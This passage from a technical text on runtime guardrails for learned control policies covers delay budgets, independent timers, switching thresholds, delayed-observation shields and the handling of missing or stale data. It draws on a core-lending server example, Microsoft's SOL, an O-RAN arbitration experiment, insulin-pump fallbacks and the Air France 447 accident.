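or about one. But whatever causes a false alarm, such as an unusual program on the server, often lasts longer than 100 ms. If each false alarm is followed by another half the time, the number is

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 864,000 = 2,160 a day.

Long runs of alarms are counted more than once in the total of 2,160 cases. There are about 1,080 separate runs, and with a 10 s hold after each switch, the fallback would still be in control for almost three hours a day. Both calculations use the same 1% single-alarm rate, so an engineer has to use the server's own records to measure how often one alarm follows another.

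Requiring three alarms in a row also makes the monitor slower to react to real failures. With decisions 100 ms apart, the third alarm comes at least 200 ms after the first, and one missed alarm restarts the count. A monitor that flags each bad decision independently with a probability of 90% needs an average of 3.7 decisions to produce three alarms in a row. If the probability is 50%, it needs an average of 14 decisions, compared with 2 for a single alarm.

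The extra 200 ms matters more when the latest reading is wrong, because the envelope test relies on that reading to check every loan. Suppose the counter sticks at 14 with 10 cores on loan, just as true demand starts to rise from 16. If the guardrail acts on the first alarm, the cores return after 200 ms, when demand is at most 22 and the customer has 22 cores. If it waits for the third alarm, they return after 400 ms, when demand may be 28 and the customer 6 cores short.

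The engineer could protect against this delay by never lending more than 4 cores at a reading of 14, but that would waste capacity all day. A graduated response wastes less. The guardrail cuts the loan from 10 cores to 4 at the first alarm and takes back the rest at the third. The first cut takes effect after 200 ms and gives the customer 28 cores, which is enough until the other 4 return at 400 ms. An isolated false alarm then takes 6 cores from the background jobs for one step, instead of all 10 for 10 s.

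## Meeting the deadline

Lent cores must be back with the customer within 200 ms after demand rises enough to need them. Four stages must fit within that time, and if one overruns, the 10-core limit at a reading of 14 is no longer safe.

### The delay budget

| Stage | Longest time allowed | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement age | 100 ms | Demand rises just after one reading and shows up only in the next |
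| Inference | 40 ms | The policy computes its proposal |
| Checking | 5 ms | The release check tests the proposal |
| Actuation | 55 ms | The server moves the cores |

The total is 100 + 40 + 5 + 55 = 200 ms. Suppose the server takes readings at 0 and 100 ms, and demand rises just after the first. The policy receives the new reading at 100 ms and finishes by 140 ms, the check finishes by 145 ms, and the customer has its cores by 200 ms. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) divides delay in nearly the same way, into observation, inference and execution, to which a guardrail adds the time for checking.

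Waiting for a reading takes up half of the time budget. Taking readings every 50 ms would shorten the wait by up to 50 ms, which is more time than a model that answered instantly would save.

Demand may rise by its full 3 cores at the start of a step, so the engineer has to count even a small overrun into a step as a whole step. On the server, a delay of 201 ms therefore requires the same 3 cores as a delay of 300 ms. *Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning over Unreliable Communication Channels using Homomorphic State Encoding* (2025) also rounds delays up to whole steps.

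Designers can easily underestimate the age of a measurement. If the server averages its last three readings to smooth out noise, the average runs one step behind a steady rise and can be 3 cores too low. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) shows that this kind of lag can carry a controller with a barrier function across its safety boundary, because the controller holds back its correction. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) describes a similar lag in a monitor for radio networks. The monitor compares the last L samples to detect false measurements, so its result describes the system as it was L − 1 steps earlier. That lag counts towards the total delay, during which the system must not be able to leave the recoverable set.

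How much delay a system can tolerate depends on how its errors grow. Demand on the server rises by a fixed amount per step, but in Al-Eryani's model of radio cells, an uncorrected overload grows by up to 8% per step in one version and 48% in another. At those rates, an overload more than doubles in ten steps in the slower version and in two steps in the faster one. Al-Eryani leaves the formula for the longest tolerable delay to a companion paper with Baroudi, listed as in preparation.

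Actuation ends when the system changes, which may be well after the actuator acknowledges the command. *SoK* (2026), a review of decision software in network control loops, treats the acknowledgement and the later change in measured performance as separate milestones. In *Taming the Agentic RAN*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) found an extreme case in OpenAirInterface, a free software version of a 5G network. Its standard interface for dividing up radio capacity acknowledged commands without carrying them out, so timing the acknowledgements would not have measured actuation time. After writing their own enforcement code, they confirmed that raising one user's quota from 13 to 38 blocks of radio capacity increased that user's data rate from 17.0 to 43.1 megabits per second.

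Timing an effect from another machine is harder because the reports are delayed. *Efficient Runtime Verification of Real-Time Systems under Parametric Communication Delays* (Fränzle, Grosen and colleagues, 2026) provides monitoring algorithms for delays of unknown size. The spacing between reports can still reveal a missed deadline. Suppose the server reports when it receives an order to return cores and again when it has returned them, and the reports arrive 70 ms apart. If the reporting delay varies by at most 10 ms, the return took at least 60 ms and exceeded its 55 ms budget.

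### Why the slowest cases set the limit

One inference in 1,000 on the server exceeds 40 ms and may take 120 ms. At ten decisions a second, a slow inference comes every 100 s on average. If the other 999 take 30 ms each, the average time is only 30.09 ms and 99% of inferences finish in 30 ms, so an engineer who checked only those two figures would miss the slow ones.

The engineer can allow for the slow inferences or cut them off. Allowing 120 ms raises the total delay to 280 ms, which counts as three steps, and the limit at a reading of 14 becomes

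32 − (14 + 2) − (3 × 3) = 7 cores.

This lower limit applies at all times, because nobody knows in advance which inference will be slow. Cutting off every inference at 40 ms keeps the limit at 10 cores but causes

0.001 × 864,000 = 864 fallbacks a day.

At a steady reading of 14, the longer allowance gives up 3 cores all day, or 72 core-hours. The cut-off gives up only about 0.24 core-hours if each fallback takes back 10 cores for a single step. A 10 s hold after each switch raises the cut-off's loss to as much as 24 core-hours, and at a hold of 30 s the two options lose the same amount. The cut-off therefore looks better, unless the background jobs lose a lot of work each time the server interrupts them.

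The count of 864 assumes that the guardrail also stops the late inference. Otherwise, an inference that starts at 0 ms and takes 120 ms is still running when the next reading arrives at 100 ms. The next inference then has only 20 ms before its own cut-off at 140 ms, so one slow inference can cause two fallbacks. Slow inferences may also come in groups. If the policy shares the processor with the customer's programs, it may be slowest when demand rises.

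A smaller model may avoid the problem, and for some radio functions it is the only option. *When AI has no time to think* (Soldati, Tatino and colleagues, 2026), an article from the equipment maker Ericsson, gives the example of link adaptation, which chooses how densely to encode data for the current signal. At mid-band frequencies, link adaptation has about 10 to 30 millionths of a second to fetch and convert the input data, move it through memory and run the model, even in the worst case.

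Small models often run faster on an ordinary processor than on a graphics processor, because the overhead of using the graphics processor outweighs its speed. Models with 0.5 to 1 million parameters missed the link-adaptation deadline on both types. Ericsson's solution is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. In the company's own evaluation, a model with about 115,000 parameters was too slow, but a distilled model with about 3,500 met the deadline and performed almost as well as the larger one in three test deployments not used in training. A model of the same small size trained directly on the task performed 10–25% worse.

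### What must run before each action

Belter and Głąbowski propose matching the amount of checking to the speed of the loop. Fast loops leave time for only a few checks before an action, while slower ones allow deeper analysis. Some checks can also run alongside the loop. The server's checks could be divided as follows.

| When it runs | Work | Why it can run then |
|---|---|---|
| Before every release | Tests of scope, freshness, the envelope and expiry | An unsafe loan could go through without them |
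| While the policy computes | Uncertainty score, and a test of the loan already in force | Both need only the reading |
| After the action | Copying the log to disk and tracking results | Neither can change this action |

The uncertainty checks that Rotman and colleagues timed took 0.5 to 4 ms. The slowest would use most of the 5 ms allowed for checking if it ran after inference, but it would fit easily within the policy's 40 ms if it ran on another core during inference. The guardrail has to match each score to its reading so that it doesn't use a score for an old reading to approve a new proposal.

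Testing the existing loan while the policy computes could prevent most of the 864 fallbacks. If 8 cores are on loan and the new reading is 14, the loan is below the limit of 10 and can stay in place even if the policy is late. If the new reading is 17, the limit falls to 7, and the guardrail can order one core back within 5 ms of the reading. With this test, a slow inference delays only new loans. But the guardrail can now renew a loan without the policy, and engineers have to verify that extra path.

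### The independent timer

If the program that runs the policy waits for the model's output before checking the time, it can't detect a missed deadline until the model returns, or at all if the model never returns. The timer that triggers the fallback must therefore run separately, at a higher priority or on different hardware.

On the server, a loan based on the reading taken at 0 ms goes through the release check by 45 ms. It expires at 145 ms, when its replacement is due. If no replacement has arrived by then, the timer triggers the cores' return, and the customer has them by 200 ms. The timer has to run from the clock, because if a reading had to start it, a failed sensor would disable the timer too.

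The expiry time should be a fixed interval after the reading, here 145 ms. Suppose the policy runs on another computer and the release reaches the server at 95 ms instead of 45 ms. A timer that allowed 100 ms from arrival would not act until 195 ms, and the cores would return at 250 ms. By then demand may be 25 cores, and a customer left with 22 would be 3 short. Timestamps on the readings let the server calculate the expiry time if the two computers' clocks agree.

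*Real-Time dApps for AI-RAN* (2026) lists 39 radio functions and gives each one either a deadline or an age after which its result loses value. A late proposal on the server may still be useful. A loan that the policy proposes at 120 ms could be safe, but the original reading is out of date by then. The guardrail would have to test the loan against the reading from 100 ms, so discarding the proposal is simpler.

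### Switching back without rapid switching

After a fallback, the guardrail needs a rule for returning control to the policy. If it uses the same threshold to trigger the fallback and to return control, small changes near that threshold can cause rapid switching between the two controllers. Each switch interrupts the background jobs, and switching can itself be dangerous, as it was for the delivery robot with two fallbacks.

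On the server, measurement error alone can make readings alternate between 14 and 15 while demand stays at 13, and the loan can then jump between 10 cores and 0.

Using separate thresholds for switching to the fallback and switching back prevents this. Readings of a constant demand can differ by up to 4 cores, so the thresholds must be more than 4 cores apart. For example, the guardrail could switch to the fallback at a reading of 15 and return control at 10 or below. However, after a switch, the server would lend nothing at readings from 11 to 14, even though it could safely lend 10 to 13 cores.

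A minimum time between switches also helps, but it should delay only the return to the policy. If it also delayed the switch to the fallback, the customer could run short of cores during the wait. The minimum should be longer than the reaction delay, so that the guardrail can measure the effect of one switch before making another.

The policy can keep computing while the fallback is in control, so the guardrail can check whether the policy is meeting its deadline again. The guardrail might require 100 on-time inferences in a row, which takes 10 s. A healthy policy that is late on one inference in 1,000 would fail this test about one time in ten and have to wait longer.

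Alvarez-Merino, Ramirez-Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Multi-Connectivity Strategies for Reliable Low-Latency Uplink Communications*, use a minimum time in a rule-based controller for a vehicle connected to two mobile networks. The controller sends data over a preferred network and moves to the other when the preferred one deteriorates and the alternative is better. Its reaction takes at most

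observation interval + 100 ms,

because it makes a decision every 100 ms. Signal strength and transmission power arrive once a second, so a reaction to them can take 1.1 s. Packet delay is usually a faster signal, but when a connection slows down, the evidence that it has slowed also arrives late.

The controller returns to the preferred network as soon as that network is back within its thresholds or no worse than the other. Since the thresholds for leaving and returning are the same, the minimum time is the main protection against rapid switching. It is 1 s for rules based on radio signals alone and 100 ms for rules that include packet delay. With a decision every 100 ms, the shorter minimum still allows a switch at every decision. Alvarez-Merino and colleagues tested the rules on recorded measurements, not on live traffic. They also tried sending each packet over both networks during bad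 periods. Duplication starts as soon as the controller detects a problem, without waiting for the next decision, but it uses more data.

### The O-RAN arbitration experiment

O-RAN is a set of open standards for mobile radio networks. *SoK* puts O-RAN's faster standard control loops at about 10 ms to 1 s and its slower ones above 1 s. In these networks, programs from different vendors can change the same settings, and two programs that each behave sensibly alone can cause rapid changes when they run together.

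Hashemi Natanzi and Tang tested this on a 5G system with simulated radio. One program protects a group of users who need fast responses by raising their quota of radio capacity when packets are slow. The other saves energy by lowering the cell's total capacity when much of it is idle. A larger quota leaves more capacity idle, so the energy program cuts the total, packets slow down again, and the first program raises the quota further.

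Old data make the conflict worse. A program keeps changing a setting in the same direction until it can see the effect of its own earlier changes. It therefore overshoots by at least

δ × (τ / T, rounded up),

where δ is the size of each change, τ is the loop delay and T is the time between the program's actions. With changes of 2 blocks, a 7 s delay and an action every 5 s, the overshoot is at least 4 blocks.

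The remedy is an arbiter called AURA. Each proposal includes its effect on the shared settings, its priority and how long it remains valid. AURA accepts a proposal only if the resulting settings are within the capacity limits, the setting has not changed within a minimum interval, and the change is large enough to matter. The proof that the system settles requires this interval to be longer than the loop delay, so that each change is based on measurements that reflect the previous one.

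Enforcing a decision took a median of 264.7 ms over 750 measurements, with a range of 216.6 to 338.9 ms. The researchers added the programs' 5 s period and an estimated 1 s for observation, for a total of about 6.3 s. They rounded this up to a loop delay of about 7 s and set the minimum interval to 8 s. The test software will not start unless the interval is longer than the estimated delay. The paper calls enforcement the bottleneck, but by its own figures the 5 s period accounts for most of the delay.

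The table gives averages over five runs of six minutes for each arrangement.

| Result | Fixed settings | Quota program alone | Both programs, no arbiter | Both programs with AURA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing in total capacity after the first 40 s | 0 blocks | 0 blocks | 8.4 blocks | 0.4 blocks |
| Time other users were below their data-rate target | 0.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% | 0.3% |
| Time protected users were above their delay target | 82.8% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 92.9% |

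AURA kept the settings steady and protected the other users, but the minimum interval between changes contributed little. Of the 548 proposals that AURA rejected, 537 broke the capacity limits and only 11 came too soon after an earlier change. The quota program harmed the other users more when it ran alone than when both programs ran. Much of the benefit for those users therefore came from limiting a single program.

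The evidence for lasting oscillation is also weak. When the load rose a second time without the arbiter, total capacity moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs, so only one run reached the predicted 4. The protected users gained nothing from AURA, but the simulated radio was so erratic that they usually missed their delay target even with fixed settings. Both programs followed fixed rules, and the researchers leave tests with learned policies to future work.

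AURA's minimum interval applies to every change, including an urgent increase for the protected users, which may have to wait up to 8 s.

### Shielding when observations arrive late

An ordinary shield looks up the safe actions for the current state, which it cannot do when observations arrive late. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) presents shields for a known maximum delay of δ steps. The shield uses the last observed state and the δ actions chosen since then to work out every state the system could be in now. It allows only actions that keep the system safe in all of them.

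The shield has to track pending actions because their effects are not yet visible. Suppose a Kubernetes policy adds two replicas every 15 s, but new replicas take 45 s to start. The policy could request six before the first two are running. A check that counted only running replicas might approve each request and still let the total exceed the machine's capacity.

The number of cases can grow exponentially with the delay. To limit this growth, the program first calculates which states are safe with a delay of one step and discards the rest, since a state that is unsafe with a short delay is also unsafe with a longer one. It then repeats this for a delay of two steps, and so on. If the policy chooses an unsafe action, the shield picks a replacement that keeps the system as far as possible from unsafe states, averaged over all the states it may be in.

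The team tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with steps of 0.5 s. In one scenario, two cars approached an intersection, and the shield controlled one car and received delayed observations of the other. The controlled car avoided a collision in every test and braked earlier when the delay was longer. Computing the shield in advance took 13 s for a one-step delay and 167 s for a three-step delay.

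But a longer delay also made the shield switch on and off more often. It kept intervening to guard against the worst the other driver could do, then releasing control because the worst rarely happened. In another scenario, with pedestrians, rounding positions and speeds to fixed steps sometimes left the shield with no safe action. No test broke the safety rule, but the guarantee did not cover those moments.

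In a simpler test of how much delay hurt performance, a robot collected treasures on a grid while avoiding a child who chased it. The table gives averages over 100 games of 2,000 steps each.

| Delay in steps | Treasures collected | Interventions by the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 90.9 |
| 1 | 34.3 | 107.5 |
| 2 | 31.5 | 114.1 |
| 3 | 26.8 | 122.0 |

A three-step delay reduced the score by 37%, and the first step accounted for about half of that loss. A learned policy may also lose performance because it acts on old data. In *Robust Remote Reinforcement Learning over Unreliable Communication Channels using Homomorphic State Encoding*, PPO performed significantly worse under delays taken from 5G measurements.

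*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a later thesis, presents shields for late observations that can be placed before or after the policy. Its driving tests cover the same two kinds of collision in the same simulator. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers have not yet fully combined safe learning with methods for handling delay. It also finds no standard benchmark that varies delay length, delay irregularity and data loss.

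Barrier functions need a similar correction when commands take effect late. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) predicts the state in which the command will take effect and applies the safety condition there. The method has not yet been tested on embedded hardware with the delay estimated during operation. If the real delay is longer than the estimate, the controller applies the condition to the wrong state. A shield has the same weakness when an observation is delayed beyond the assumed maximum, so both methods still need the independent timer.

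## When data are missing or stale

The server's independent timer takes back the lent cores when no new release arrives, whatever the reason. This is safe but wasteful, since one lost message calls for less caution than a dead sensor. The timer also can't detect an old reading that looks current, because releases based on that reading keep arriving on time.

### Four kinds of missing data

A lost sample is a single missing reading followed by a normal one. For example, a full message queue might drop the reading due at 100 ms and deliver the one due at 200 ms. A long outage also starts with a missing reading, and nobody can tell the two apart at the first gap, so the response to that gap has to be safe for an outage.

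A frozen value is harder to notice. Suppose the server's counter stops working at a reading of 14, but the program that forwards its readings keeps sending 14 every 100 ms with a new timestamp. The timestamps show only that the forwarding program works. For the fault to be detectable, the counter itself has to attach the time of measurement to each reading, or a number that rises by one with each measurement.

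Checking for repeated values is a weaker test. If a healthy counter repeats its previous reading half the time, a run of 20 identical readings will occur by chance a little less than once a day. A guardrail that waited for such a run would take about 2 s to detect a frozen counter, but the customer's demand could rise from 16 cores to all 32 in 0.6 s.

Data can also go missing because the system is under heavy load. Wang and colleagues explain in *SOL* that the management software on Microsoft's cloud servers runs at a lower priority than customers' programs. A surge in demand can therefore stop it from taking measurements.

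In that case, a missing reading is evidence of high demand. Suppose demand is rising fast in 1% of steps, and the server loses 20% of its readings in those steps but only 0.1% in the others. Over 100,000 steps, it loses 200 readings during fast rises and 99 at other times, so about two-thirds of the missing readings coincide with a fast rise. Software that filled each gap with the customer's average demand would usually guess too low.

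### How quickly the loan has to shrink

The limit of 10 cores at a reading of 14 assumes that the reading comes from the current step. Each missed reading gives demand one more step in which to grow unseen. With k readings missed in a row, the limit becomes

L(k) = C − (m + e) − g × (d + k),

or zero if the result is negative. The table starts from a last reading of 14, when true demand may be 16.

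| Readings missed in a row | Largest safe loan | Highest demand before the next reading is due | Shortage if the loan stays at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 cores | 19 cores | None |
| 1 | 7 | 22 | None |
| 2 | 4 | 25 | 3 cores |
| 3 | 1 | 28 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 | 31 | 9 |
| 5 | 0 | 32, the whole machine | 10 |

A guardrail that held the last value would keep lending 10 cores throughout. After five missed readings, the customer could be short of all 10.

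The guardrail has to act at the first missed reading, even though the customer cannot be short of cores yet. The 3 cores that it orders back at that point arrive by 200 ms, when demand may be 22 cores, and they cover the growth of the next step. The guardrail can still wait up to 40 ms for a late reading, because it can cut or keep an existing loan without running the policy and so doesn't need the time that the delay budget reserves for inference.

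How long lending can continue depends on the last reading. If that reading was 8, the loan starts at the 16-core cap and reaches zero at the sixth missed reading. If it was 20, the loan starts at 4 cores and reaches zero at the second missed reading. The guardrail issues a new, smaller release at every step, so the independent timer is needed only if the guardrail also fails.

### Hold, estimate, widen or fall back

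The table compares four responses after two missed readings. The last two readings to arrive were 13 and 14.

| Response | What it assumes about demand | Resulting loan | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the last value | Still measures 14 | 10 cores | The possible error grows with every step |
| Estimate the missing value | Kept rising by 1 per step, to 16 | 8 cores | A sudden surge does not follow the trend |
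| Widen the range | Rose by anything up to 3 per step | 4 cores | Wastes capacity if demand was steady |
| Fall back | Nothing | 0 cores | Stops all lending, even for a harmless gap |

Only the last two loans are safe under the example's assumptions. Holding the last value works for quantities that barely change during the gap, such as the temperature of a large building over a few seconds.

An estimate is still useful for completing the policy's inputs, provided that the release check uses the widened range. It justifies a larger loan only if it adds new evidence. Suppose the server also counts the customer's incoming requests, and that count shows that demand is still within 3 cores of 14. The limit is then 32 − (14 + 3) − (3 × 2) = 9 cores. The request count would have to come from a source that keeps working when the core counter fails.

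Widening the range gives up little capacity when losses are brief. If the server loses 1% of its readings at random, it misses 8,640 a day. At a steady reading of 14, taking back 3 cores for one step each time gives up 0.72 core-hours. Falling back at every missed reading, with a 10 s hold, would leave the policy in control only half the time and give up about 120 core-hours. If the same 8,640 readings were lost in a single 14-minute outage, each method would give up about 2.4 core-hours. The advantage of widening therefore depends on how losses cluster, which an engineer can check in the server's records.

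### How SOL acts without a prediction

SOL provides the main evidence on how such responses work on real server hardware. Microsoft ran 77 kinds of management agent on its cloud servers, and Wang and colleagues judged that 35% of them could benefit from learning. They built SOL to make the teams writing these agents plan for bad data and delays.

SOL runs the model and the actuator in separate loops. If too few valid readings arrive before a deadline, SOL skips the model's update and sends the actuator a default prediction from a cautious rule written by the developer. A model that is failing its accuracy check keeps learning in the background so it can recover.

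The actuator loop acts when a prediction arrives or when its maximum wait runs out. If the only prediction has expired, the actuator must take a safe action without one. Default predictions expire too, because many depend on recent readings.

The maximum wait is a period of holding the last setting, and it differs greatly between the three agents that Wang and colleagues built.

| Agent | Normal time between predictions | Longest wait | Action after that |
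|---|---|---|---|
| Processor speed | 1 s | 5 s | Return to normal speed |
| Core lending | 25 ms | 100 ms | Return all cores to the customer |
| Memory placement | 38.4 s | No limit | Leave data where they are unless results get worse |

A few seconds of wasted power do little harm, so the processor-speed agent can wait through five missed predictions. The core-lending agent has to act sooner because a customer may be short of cores. The memory agent can leave data in place because it separately monitors the share of memory accesses that go to slow memory. If that share exceeds 20%, the agent moves up to 100 of the busiest blocks back to fast memory.

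### What the SOL experiments tested

The tests of the processor-speed agent used a program that received a batch of work every 100 s and sat idle between batches. When 5% of the readings were impossible, discarding them prevented any loss of performance. When the share was much higher, the model could no longer make predictions, and the actuator's time limit returned the processor to normal speed. The agent therefore switches to the fallback as its data get worse, without a separate rule for deciding that the sensor has failed.

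In the test of late predictions, the 30 s delay began just as the program finished a batch, the worst moment because the processor was still running at high speed. Without the safeguard, the actuator waited for the model and wasted power for the full 30 s, while SOL's actuator stopped waiting after 5 s.

In a test, a model forced to choose the highest speed every time raised power use on a disk-limited program by 18% despite the accuracy check. Part of that increase probably comes from exploration, because the agent picks a random speed 10% of the time, even after the check fails. The broken model did no harm on a program that always benefited from higher speed, so a test on that program alone would have missed the fault. A separate safeguard turned off the higher speeds during long idle periods, based on how much useful work the processor had done in the last 100 s.

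The core-lending experiments used an image-recognition service and a translation service. When the model stopped for 1 s as demand rose, SOL's actuator had no more information about demand than the version that waited for the model, but it returned the cores anyway. This fallback still worked because returning every core requires no demand reading. When the researchers forced the model to underestimate demand, the default predictions reduced the harm to the customer, but SOL lent fewer cores.

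The memory agent must decide how often to check which parts of memory a program is using. Infrequent checks leave it with older data, but each check slows the program slightly. With no safeguards, checking every 9.6 s instead of every 0.3 s met the performance target as little as 9% of the time. The learned agent chose a different rate for each block of memory and cut the disruption from checking by up to 48% compared with the fastest rate.

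The agent checks a random 10% of blocks at the fastest rate to find out whether it is checking too rarely. If its chosen rates miss more than 25% of the accesses in that sample, it uses a default that moves only the least-used 5% of blocks to slow memory. This accuracy check avoided the long violation on the hard-to-learn workload, which alternated between 150 s of work and 80 s of sleep.

With all its safeguards, the SOL version of the core-lending agent has 1,990 lines of code, only 90 more than the original. But the experiments did not test some of the hardest cases, such as a reading frozen at a plausible value or the loss of the readings that the result-based safeguards use.

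SOL's two loops are also threads of one process, so a crash would stop both. In case this happens, SOL requires a clean-up function that operators can call at any time to restore the server. A busy host can also delay the actuator, because the whole agent runs at low priority. SOL therefore limits harm in the conditions tested but has no proven bound on it. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026), a survey of algorithms that use predictions, notes that monitoring a system's performance or keeping a simpler method as a fallback does not give it a mathematical guarantee.

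### Work since SOL

Saxena and colleagues proposed operating-system guardrails in 2025, partly in response to SOL. They object that SOL ties each check to one agent, which makes it hard to express a goal that several agents affect, such as giving every program a fair share of processor time. They also object that developers have to write the checks as ordinary code. In their design, a developer states the rule and the system generates the monitor.

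The monitors read their measurements from a shared store, so they too can use stale data. In the LinnOS example, the published rule checks the stored error rate but not its age. If the code that updates the rate stopped while the rate was at 3%, the check would keep passing. Storing a timestamp with each value and treating an old value as a violation would prevent this.

The guardrails are now part of LDOS, a larger project at four US universities. SIGOPS, a professional society for operating-systems research, describes the project in its article *LDOS*. SOL trains its models on each server while they run, whereas LDOS trains policies in advance, monitors them in operation and retrains them offline if they do badly. The team has also used formal verification to guide the training of policies that control network traffic and online services. The article identifies the resources needed to collect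 enough data from live systems as a major obstacle, but reports no tests in which readings go missing during operation.

*Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of control systems that run partly in the cloud, finds many learned components that improve prediction or scheduling in simulation. Fewer studies show a system operating safely through a cloud outage or returning to the old model after a bad update.

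### Insulin delivery when glucose readings stop

Automated insulin delivery has operated for much longer with a sensor that regularly stops giving usable readings. The sensor sits under the skin and measures glucose every few minutes, and a controller adjusts the pump. Medtronic's MiniMed systems use conventional control formulas instead of a trained policy, but they still need a fallback for missing data.

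That fallback has two stages. The pump first enters safe basal mode, delivering background insulin at a fixed rate. If the problem outlasts a time limit, the system leaves automatic mode and the user takes over. On the MiniMed 670G, the limit is 1.5 hours, according to the trial *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart*.

An insulin pump can stop delivery but cannot remove insulin it has already delivered, which acts for hours. The controller therefore has to limit each dose in case the next readings never arrive.

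In the main trial of a later MiniMed system, participants spent more than 94% of their time in automatic mode and left it 1.2 times a week on average. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* gives the most common reasons. Users turned the mode off 0.3 times a week. Safe basal ran out 0.3 times a week because the sensor lacked a calibration (a reference reading that the user supplies) and 0.2 times a week because the sensor had expired. These two data problems account for about 40% of exits, and the system could have warned the user of both in advance.

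About a quarter of the exits happened overnight, when the user might be asleep and slow to take over. Over more than 20,000 days, the trial recorded no case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin. The one severe episode of low glucose came during the run-in, before the study phase. These results are reassuring, but they cover the whole trial, not just the hours without readings.

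Exit rates vary with the system and its users:

- Among 4,120 people using the MiniMed 780G in daily life, *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* found 0.9 exits a week, of which the system triggered 0.4 and users 0.5.
- In children and adolescents new to a hybrid system, *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system* found 8.4 exits a week in the first two weeks and 4.2 by the third month.
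- *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents* gives the same early figures and reports that the rate then stayed stable for the rest of the year.

Many exits have causes other than missing data. The trial of two insulins recorded 1,194 exits on the MiniMed 670G. High glucose caused 30% of them, and another 28% came after the controller had delivered its maximum rate for 4 hours or its minimum for 2.5 hours, followed by the period in safe basal. The cause of 27% is unknown. Time limits at the maximum and minimum rates can also catch a frozen sensor, because a reading stuck at a high value would keep the pump at its maximum.

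In *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children*, children aged 7 to 13 used the sensor a median of 90.9% of the time but automatic mode only 80.6%. Lack of sensor use therefore accounts for roughly half of the time outside automatic mode.

Communication faults matter more in systems assembled from separate devices. Connection and communication problems made up 27% of the issues reported by users of Loop, an open-source program, in *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, more than any other kind. Loop was adjusting the background dose at least 83% of the time, but missing data made it impossible to tell whether it was in control for the other 17%. A guardrail's log should record when the fallback is active, so that a gap in the log does not look like normal operation.

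### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost reliable airspeed readings over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, and 4 minutes 23 seconds later the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. The automation followed rules written by engineers rather than a learned policy, but the accident is relevant here because of how those rules handled missing data.

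The aircraft had three airspeed systems, each with its own probe and computer. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's accident investigator, the flight-control computers normally used the middle value. If one value differed too much from the others, the computers rejected it and averaged the remaining two. If those two then disagreed, the computers rejected both.

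Voting of this kind protects against one faulty probe, but ice crystals probably blocked all three. Their readings dropped within about four seconds of one another. The autopilot disconnected, and the automatic thrust control disconnected about three seconds later. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, a loss of lift that occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle.

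The pilots therefore took over with less protection than usual and without the airspeed readings whose loss had caused the handover. The captain was resting. According to BEA's *Safety Investigation into the accident on 1 June 2009* (2011), neither copilot had practised flying manually at high altitude or handling unreliable airspeed there. The flying pilot raised the nose, and in less than a minute the aircraft left the range of conditions in which it could fly safely. The speed was invalid for 29 s on the left display and 54 s on the standby instrument, which was short compared with the emergency that followed.

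The crew had a fallback that did not depend on airspeed. In the procedure for unreliable airspeed, they turn off the automatic systems and set a known nose angle and engine thrust, first from memory and then from a table. The copilots recognised that they had lost the airspeed readings but did not call for the procedure. In a simulation of the first 54 s without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its nose angle and altitude changed little. Over this short period, holding the controls steady would have been safer than the corrections the pilot made.

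The stall warning had a more serious flaw. It relied on sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air, and the computers treated those sensors as invalid whenever all three measured speeds were below 60 knots. This rule was meant to prevent false warnings, since the sensors need enough airflow to work. But as the stall deepened, the measured speeds fell below 60 knots and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speeds became valid and the warning started again.

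The computers had treated missing data as the absence of danger. A monitor needs a separate result for "unknown", and an active alarm should stay on until valid data show that the danger has passed. On the server, it would be the same mistake to cancel an alarm about the customer's waiting time because the waiting-time counter had stopped.

The rule for returning from the fallback was also weak. The flight director, a display that guides the pilot's control movements, disappeared when the computers rejected the airspeed readings. It came back automatically once two readings had agreed for about a second. BEA warns that two blocked probes can give the same wrong speed. On this flight, the display disappeared and returned several times, and for about 10 seconds it guided the pilot to climb at 6,000 feet per minute. The autopilot had a stricter rule and would have stayed off until the crew turned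 it back on.

BEA also studied 13 earlier losses of reliable airspeed on similar Airbus aircraft, the longest of which lasted 3 minutes 20 seconds. All 13 aircraft stayed within safe flight conditions, although the records contain no evidence that any crew followed the procedure. In most cases the automatic thrust control had locked the engines at their last setting, and the crews left them there for tens of seconds. The stall warning sounded in nine of the events. In a wider set of 17 reports, many crews considered the warning inconsistent with the situation. Handing over to a person usually worked, but the crews did not respond as the designers had assumed.

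## When data are noisy or wrong

A wrong reading can arrive on time, carry a valid timestamp and fall within the normal range. It then passes the tests for missing and stale data, and the guardrail calculates the safe loan from a false number. The right protection depends on whether the error changes between readings, whether it affects one sensor or several, and whether it is deliberate.

### Four kinds of error

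With random noise, each reading is off by a different, unpredictable amount. In the server example, a customer who steadily uses 14 cores produces readings scattered between 12 and 16.

A steady bias shifts every reading by the same amount. For example, a counter that leaves out work the operating system does for the customer, such as handling network traffic, might always read 5 cores too low. Some biases grow over time, which engineers call drift, and others grow with the quantity being measured. A counter that misses about a quarter of the customer's work reads 14 when the customer uses 19 cores, but it correctly reads zero when the customer is idle.

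A shared fault affects several sensors at once. Three counters that get their figures from the same operating system will all be wrong if that system fails to count some of the work. Ice probably caused such a fault in the three airspeed probes on Air France 447.

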